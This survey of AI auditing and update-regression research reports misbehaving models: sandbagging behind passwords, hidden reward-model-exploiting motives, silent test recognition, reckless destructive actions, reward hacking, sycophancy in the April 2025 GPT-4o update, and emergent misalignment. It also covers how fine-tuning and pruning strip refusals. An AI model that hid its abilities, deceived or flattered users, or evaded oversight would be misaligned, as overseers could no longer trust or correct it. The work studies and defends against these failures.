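Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one model to describe an activation in a few short passages. As a partial check on the description, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from it alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. For the Claude models in the study, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions still contain false details, such as quotations that were never in the text. Their general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

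### Why the choice of input still matters

All of these methods read activations from a particular run, so the assessor has to choose an input first. If the prompt lacks a backdoor's trigger, the activations may reflect only the model's normal behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people and asked the oracle about their favourite foods and sports. The three openly available models averaged about 14% accuracy, and each test prompt to the model contained the person's name, which an auditor who didn't know the names would have had to guess.

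Internal access makes the choice of input less critical, because a prompt can lead a model to represent something without acting on it. The models with secret words never revealed them, yet the oracle could sometimes find the word in the activations from an ordinary refusal. Internal access helps most with behaviour that is active much of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't describe its own backdoor trigger, in which case a method that relies on verbal descriptions might miss the trigger even with the right input.

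### Audits with and without internal access

The largest comparison so far favours black-box tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russian interests. The researchers installed each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

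| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (internal) | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Text completion has the model being tested continue plain text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. None of them reads activations. The same techniques without the helper did no better than chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well.

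The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty, which alters activations to make the model more candid, led models to admit faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

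Whether internal tools helped depended on the hidden behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, because the output of the two internal tools pointed to a topic to ask about. Two of the automated prompting tools did as well as the oracle, with 15 runs each. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated other users normally. None of the internal tools helped with these models, probably because the activations came from 50 general prompts that did not trigger the behaviour. Automated user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, because the models generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

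A stronger investigator might make better use of internal tools. All the behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer internal traces than behaviour that emerges during ordinary training.

In an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, human auditors did badly at detecting models that conceal their abilities in tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Such concealment is the main threat to a safety argument based on limited capability. One team prepared five models, of which two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits such as double negatives. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and linear probes for deception.

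The auditors identified one of the two models that hid their abilities, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts because they correctly signalled deception in one model on many tasks. However, double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust.

The auditors then had a further 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both models that had hidden their abilities. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning was still their best detection method. It requires access to the weights, but the auditors used that access to change the model and run it again, not to read anything inside it. The experiment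 covered only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

Internal evidence was more useful when the auditor had to explain odd behaviour. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes. All the quirks came from a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores replies during training. When the investigator could read descriptions of the activations, it identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools.

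Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of this experiment. They had directions for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The descriptions did not help investigators find significantly more quirks. They also varied with the layer the activations came from, and those from readers trained on a later layer never included the motive. When investigators could search only the part of the training data containing the planted documents, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

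These results are compatible with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, because varied prompts are good at provoking a hidden behaviour, while activations can help explain the behaviour once it has been provoked. A success rate of 15% is still low for a safety audit, and the investigators had only one model to explain.

### How developers use internal evidence

Anthropic has used internal evidence in much the same way before releasing models. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations and found signs that the model had worked out 491 before the tool replied. References to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result, so they concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which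 traces how internal features affect the output, also indicated that the model had calculated 491 beforehand.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The activations contained references to the other language long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In both cases, the internal evidence helped explain a problem that running the model had already exposed.

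Internal evidence can also help show whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each reply and looked for descriptions that mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. They appeared in under 1% of ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the method works. But the method can miss suspicion, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparison. In a test involving blackmail, it found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

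Similar evidence appears in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the internals indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, teaching the model that such actions are forbidden may do little to prevent them.

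Developers expect to need more of this evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given higher priority to monitoring activations and investigating misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical problems.

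Monitoring a model in use partly removes the problem of choosing inputs. If a user types the trigger, the monitor reads the activations from that run, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes linear probes that detect cheating on tasks as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Describing activations in words takes too much computation for monitoring, at about 500 tokens per activation. A monitor also has to recognise the harmful behaviour and keep doing so after the developer changes the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their activation readers seem to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully.

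## What do updates change that nobody intended?

An update can stop a monitor from working, and it can damage behaviour the developer did not mean to change. Software engineers look for such damage by rerunning regression tests, which check whether what worked before a change still works. Developers of neural networks often look first at a benchmark score, which can rise even though the model now fails on cases it used to handle.

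### Losses behind a better average

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 100 cases. The old version gets 80 right. The new version gets 6 of those wrong but 10 of the other 20 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an update raises accuracy on 100 cases from 80% to 84% by fixing ten errors and introducing six. The six new errors are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, which here is 6%. A customer who relied on the old version may care more about the share of its correct answers that were lost, which is 6/80, or 7.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022)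 adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. This is 6/16, so keeping the old version would have avoided 37.5% of the new one's errors.

The two accuracy figures don't determine any of these rates. If the new version loses L cases, it has to gain L + 4 to reach 84, and it can gain at most 20, so L could be anything from 0 to 16. To find L, the developer needs the old version's answer to every case. Checking only borderline cases isn't enough, because negative flips typically include mistakes that the new version makes with high confidence, according to *ELODI* (2022).

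Updates can also make a model vulnerable to attacks on inputs where the old version withstood them, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes.

Flips are harder to count in a chatbot, because it picks tokens partly at random. If both versions refuse a certain request 95% of the time, one run of each has a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) of showing a negative flip, although nothing has changed. A tester has to run each request many times on both versions and compare the rates.

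### Retraining, compression and new versions

Further training, lower numerical precision, new prompts and changes to the serving software have all caused measurable damage.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, compared training and precision changes on small text classifiers. They made three successive updates to an original model: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (here, storing the weights with 8 bits each). Their tool alters test inputs in ways that should have a known effect on the answer. For example, an extra space or a typing error should not change it. The tool compares the versions only on inputs that both classify correctly before alteration, so a lower score means the new version is less stable rather than less accurate.

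The tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 were serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. In one case, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 inputs that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%, a drop that accuracy alone would not have shown.

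Distillation caused the most regressions and quantisation caused only one. This is weak evidence that quantisation is safe, because the quantised model's predecessor was the distilled model, which may have had little robustness left to lose. The result also may not apply to the many language models that run at lower precision than 8 bits. All 16 regressions involved superficial changes such as spacing and capitals, and none involved changes of meaning such as an inserted "not".

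Customers of a hosted language model usually can't tell whether it has been updated, or how. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried to detect such changes from the outside by giving 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, but output for tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list.

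Some changes may have been side effects of greater caution. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Whether that is a regression depends on what the customer needs.

A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the service, but ordinary randomness could also explain the failure, since they saw other prompts pass in one run and fail in the next. They also cite a larger drop from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months. That share can reflect formatting as well as skill, because a line of explanation around correct code can stop it from running.

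### Narrow training, broad effects

Early research on fine-tuning and safety focused on refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which small amounts of extra training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This could happen even when the training data was harmless or when the developer trained only a small adapter.

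A different side effect, misaligned answers to unrelated questions, has since received more attention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%.

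Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. The effect can also be tied to a backdoor, so that it appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

Refusal tests are a poor way to detect broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on risky financial advice. A standard test of harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment, even though the model was giving harmful answers to innocent questions. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot and reruns only the refusal tests could easily conclude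 that its safety is intact.

Other training data has the same effect. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers reached misalignment rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Even data with no harmful content can do this to some extent. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. These rates are similar to some reported for deliberately insecure code.

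Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour within the subject it covers. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 500 million weights on bad medical advice. Before training, it recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies. Afterwards, the rate was somewhere between 9 and 29 percentage points lower. The rate did not change significantly in a control model trained the same way on correct advice. Without the control, the researchers could not have told whether the bad advice caused the drop or whether any medical fine-tuning would have.

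### How general the effect is

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions, or a few dozen, and have a language model grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded items from the subject of the training data and compared each model with its own earlier version. If misbehaviour rises from a rate r to r′, the shift is

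(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral's shift may partly reflect damage to its abilities, since it also lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests. Qwen3.8's may partly reflect the training method, because the adapters changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the ranking could change with repeated runs.

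As with accuracy, an average misalignment score can hide the behaviour that a safety assessor most needs to know about. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average on the usual eight questions, but the larger test found a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination in the same models. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its shift in deception was 0.425.

Rao and colleagues are more sceptical about how robust the effect is. They reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B, then tried to reverse it by training the model on safe financial advice. About 40 examples seemed to reverse it and make the model resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. A repair therefore needs as much testing as any other update. Domingues and colleagues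 cite evidence that after some repairs, a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when certain cues appear.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues think the apparent intent behind the training examples matters more than their content. This would explain why training on insecure code has little effect when the user in the examples asks for it, since the same code is then a helpful answer.

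A related explanation is that the model already has something like a malicious character among the many it learned from its original training text, and fine-tuning makes it more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this using a small set of directions identified in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the interventions both prevented and produced the behaviour.

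Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. Their test was unusual, though. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a small web program.

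A model may also learn to misbehave in general more easily than it learns to misbehave in one narrow way, an argument that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues. How far the misbehavior spreads seems to depend on the setting in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to cheat on tasks while a prompt assigned them a role, such as a competitor. The cheating stayed largely within that role, with a gap of 34.6 points on the study's measure of narrowness. The gap shrank to 2.0 points when the researchers first trained the models to behave in that role as they normally do.

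These explanations partly overlap, but Domingues and colleagues point out that each is based on different models, data and training methods. Nobody can yet use them to reliably identify which datasets are safe to train on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unintended changes also reach the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had tested.

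OpenAI had run benchmarks of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations had mainly covered the harm a malicious user could do and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts had also talked to the model. A small share of users had received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The model generally did well on benchmarks, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

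The A/B test was especially unsuited to finding this fault because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped cause the problem by weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Similar preferences therefore influenced both the training and the test, so a larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

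The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. All of them went into training one set of weights, which has no separate modules to keep their effects apart.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

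### Worse answers from the same weights

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers, although Anthropic had not retrained the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models.

| Fault | Began | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
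| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | 25 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing.

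The compiler bug shows how much a reply can depend on software outside the network. A fast, approximate method for finding the tokens the network had rated most probable sometimes gave completely wrong results under certain settings. An older workaround had been hiding the bug. Engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so Anthropic removed the workaround, and the same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

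Anthropic describes the effect as lower quality, not failed refusals, but a fault like this could affect safety. Suppose a model is asked for the poisonous gas recipe and assigns a 97% probability to the token that begins a refusal, 2% to "Sure" and 1% to all other tokens combined. If the software drops the top token and rescales the others, the probability of "Sure" rises from 2% to about 67%.

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before releasing such changes. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

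Some of the difficulty was statistical. Suppose a 1,000-question benchmark had been run on the live service while 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and half of those requests got a wrong answer instead of a right one. The score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 1.3 points by which a score of 80% on that many questions typically varies by chance. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would have shown no fall.

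A unit test, which checks one component by itself, might have done better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of such tests. A unit test can check whether the selection step keeps the most probable token without evaluating the resulting essay. It would still have needed to use the settings that triggered the bug.

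No inspection of the weights could have found any of these faults, because the weights had not changed. A scan would have given the same result before and after, and a proof about the network's calculations would have remained valid for the network as written down. Similarly, a payroll program with flawless source code can still print the wrong salary if the compiler mistranslates it or a memory chip fails. Its reliability depends on both the program and the machine, so engineers have to measure it on the machine that will run the program. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

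### Prompts, settings and memory in 2026

A similar episode followed in the coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were again unaffected. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three separate changes to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it in April. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made the feature delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made earlier decisions. On 16 April, Anthropic added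 an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

Anthropic did not catch the memory bug in human or automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests or use by its own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

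Static assessment could have caught this bug, but only by examining the surrounding code. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code changes along with the other code needed to understand them, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now plans to give the reviewer more of this context, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

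## Can one tell in advance whether a behaviour will survive an update?

Anthropic found the faults in Claude Code only after users complained. A developer would rather know beforehand which behaviours an update is likely to damage. Software engineers attempt a similar forecast when they judge a program's maintainability from its structure. They ask whether they can change one part separately from the others (modularity), how easily they can find the part that needs changing (analysability), whether they can change it without breaking something else (modifiability), and how easily they can check the result (testability). Tools estimate these qualities from the source code by measuring features such as size, cyclomatic complexity and cohesion, which is how closely a module's contents are related.

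### How good the forecasts are for software

These estimates are weaker than their wide use suggests. In *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) compared several of them on four systems that different companies had built to do the same job. Six hired developers did three maintenance tasks on the systems. The metrics disagreed with one another, and only large size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more work.

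In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues analysed the same tasks file by file, using software that recorded how long each developer spent on each file. They looked at 12 "code smells", patterns that programmers regard as signs of bad design. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes, they found that none was significantly associated with extra effort. Files with a smell were on average twice as long as files without one, so a smell could easily seem to add effort just because long files take more time.

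Later evidence is more favourable. In *Revisiting the Debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) studied the change histories of about 730,000 Java methods (small named blocks of code) from 47 projects. They found that earlier studies contradicted one another largely because of how they handled size. Many divided a metric by the number of lines, which doesn't remove the influence of size. For example, a two-line method with no decisions has a complexity of 1, or 0.5 per line, while a 40-line method with seven decisions has a complexity of 8, or 0.2 per line. With a better statistical adjustment for size, the metrics did help predict which methods would change. How much they helped depended on method length and on whether the researchers counted revisions or measured how large the revisions were.

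However, a method that changes often isn't necessarily hard to change. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) describes cyclomatic complexity as an indicator of structural complexity, not a validated measure of maintainability, and says that AI-written code can score well and still be hard for people to understand or extend. Software metrics therefore set only a modest standard for structural forecasts about neural networks.

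### Why networks are harder

Software metrics measure the separate parts of a program. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) argues that machine learning erodes the boundaries between parts, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one of a model's input signals changes, retraining may change the weights on all the others. Engineers therefore can't improve one part of the model in isolation.

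Behaviours in a language model are entangled too, because they share weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety still has its own directions in the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions.

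The directions strengthened both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness more than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful update. In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the update that lay along the main directions, and harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. The results were similar across five models, which suggests that these are directions in which any training has a large effect.

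### How many tokens safety training changes

Researchers have proposed several structural signs that a refusal is fragile. One is that the refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed these tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

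To measure depth, they ran the trained and base models on the same harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p is the trained model's probability and q the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the trained model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 2.0. If the trained model gives them 50% each and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, D is about 0.005. In the models Qi and colleagues tested, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

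Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

Standard training tends to be shallow, but other training methods need not be. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. Once a reply has begun harmfully, the base model already assigns a high probability to a harmful continuation, and standard training does little to change the later tokens. By contrast, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), it is greatest around the point where the model has assessed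 the request and decides whether to answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* credits greater depth with making the model more resistant to manipulation while it runs. This robustness doesn't imply that the refusal will survive further training.

### How concentrated safety is in the weights

Refusals may also be fragile if they depend on few weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight by how much it mattered for refusals and for ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusals but not much for anything else. Removing them raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, with little loss of general ability. The researchers suggested using this concentration as a measure of brittleness. But freezing the critical weights during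 fine-tuning preserved refusals only when the changes to the model were minor, perhaps because training could bypass those weights by changing others.

The critical weights also depend on the examples used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights, or groups of weights, found every time by the number found at least once. For most methods and models, it was between 0.28 and 0.72. Ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would have almost no overlap, so chance doesn't explain these results. However, the overlap fell sharply when they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary answers, from 0.62 to 0.16 with one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also couldn't reproduce a published method that locates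 safety in particular layers.

A more precise approach measures how sensitive refusals are to movement in each direction. For small changes, the damage is roughly

½ × (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

where a is the distance the weights move in a direction and λ is the sensitivity to that movement. Moving 0.1 in a direction with a sensitivity of 100 does damage of 0.5. Moving ten times as far in a direction with a sensitivity of 0.01 does damage of only 0.005.

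Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* to explain how harmless training can damage safety. Even if an update starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, training can curve towards them. Under the assumptions of their proof, the distance moved in those directions early in training grows at least with the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with t⁴. At a rate of t⁴, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

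They also tested the idea by combining the sensitivities with the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on seven datasets. The resulting score separated the riskier datasets from the benign ones, with one exception, when the model was fully fine-tuned, but it failed to separate them when LoRA adapters were used. Computing the score requires the updated weights, so the developer has to carry out the update first.

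Sensitivity measured before an update can be misleading. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that extra safety training reduced sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After the model was fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples, sensitivity rose 11-fold in part of the last layer, and the model answered most harmful requests.

### How far the weights can move

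In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far they could move a model's weights in random directions before its refusals failed. In four openly available models, safety hardly changed at first and then fell abruptly. They called the safe region a "safety basin" and proposed a score, VISAGE, that averages the margin of safety over many altered versions of the model. Computing one score with 80 prompts and 20 steps in each of three directions takes about 4,800 replies.

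There is little evidence that VISAGE predicts the effects of fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, they complied with 85.2% and 89.2% of harmful requests. The model with the higher score did comply less often, but with only two models the ranking would be right half the time by chance, and both complied with most of the requests. The score also depends on more than the weights, since removing the system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

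Random weight changes are also a poor substitute for training. In a model with 7 billion weights, if a behaviour were sensitive to changes in 1,000 directions, a random change would put only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them. Fine-tuning isn't random, and it can move the weights mainly in those directions.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the distance that fine-tuning moves a model's weights to derive a limit on how much safety the model can lose. To find the size of the basin, the researchers still had to test versions of the model with random noise added to the weights. The limit also can't cover a change of inference mode, such as turning reasoning on or off, because the weights stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that such a change can affect safety.

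Most of these indicators describe the structure of the model, but the assessor has to run it to measure them.

| Indicator | What the assessor does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in tokens | Runs the trained and base models on harmful answers | Dynamic |
| Share of weights critical to refusals | Runs the model on refusals and ordinary answers | Dynamic |
| Sensitivity to weight changes | Runs the model on safety examples and calculates gradients | Dynamic |
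| Size of the safety basin | Alters the weights and runs a safety test each time | Dynamic |
| Sensitivity combined with a weight difference | Runs the old version, then does arithmetic on the new weights | Dynamic for the old version, static for the new |
| Similarity of two weight differences | Compares their main directions | Static |

Ponkshe and colleagues used the static comparison in the last row and found that harmful updates and safety updates were never the most similar pair. If safety had a region of its own, both kinds of update would change it, so they should have been unusually similar.

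### Trying updates on a copy

A more direct method is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the kind of harmless data that customers are likely to use, then test its refusals. Guo and colleagues did this with two models, each in its standard version and in versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer before and after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers.

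| Model and extra safety examples | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
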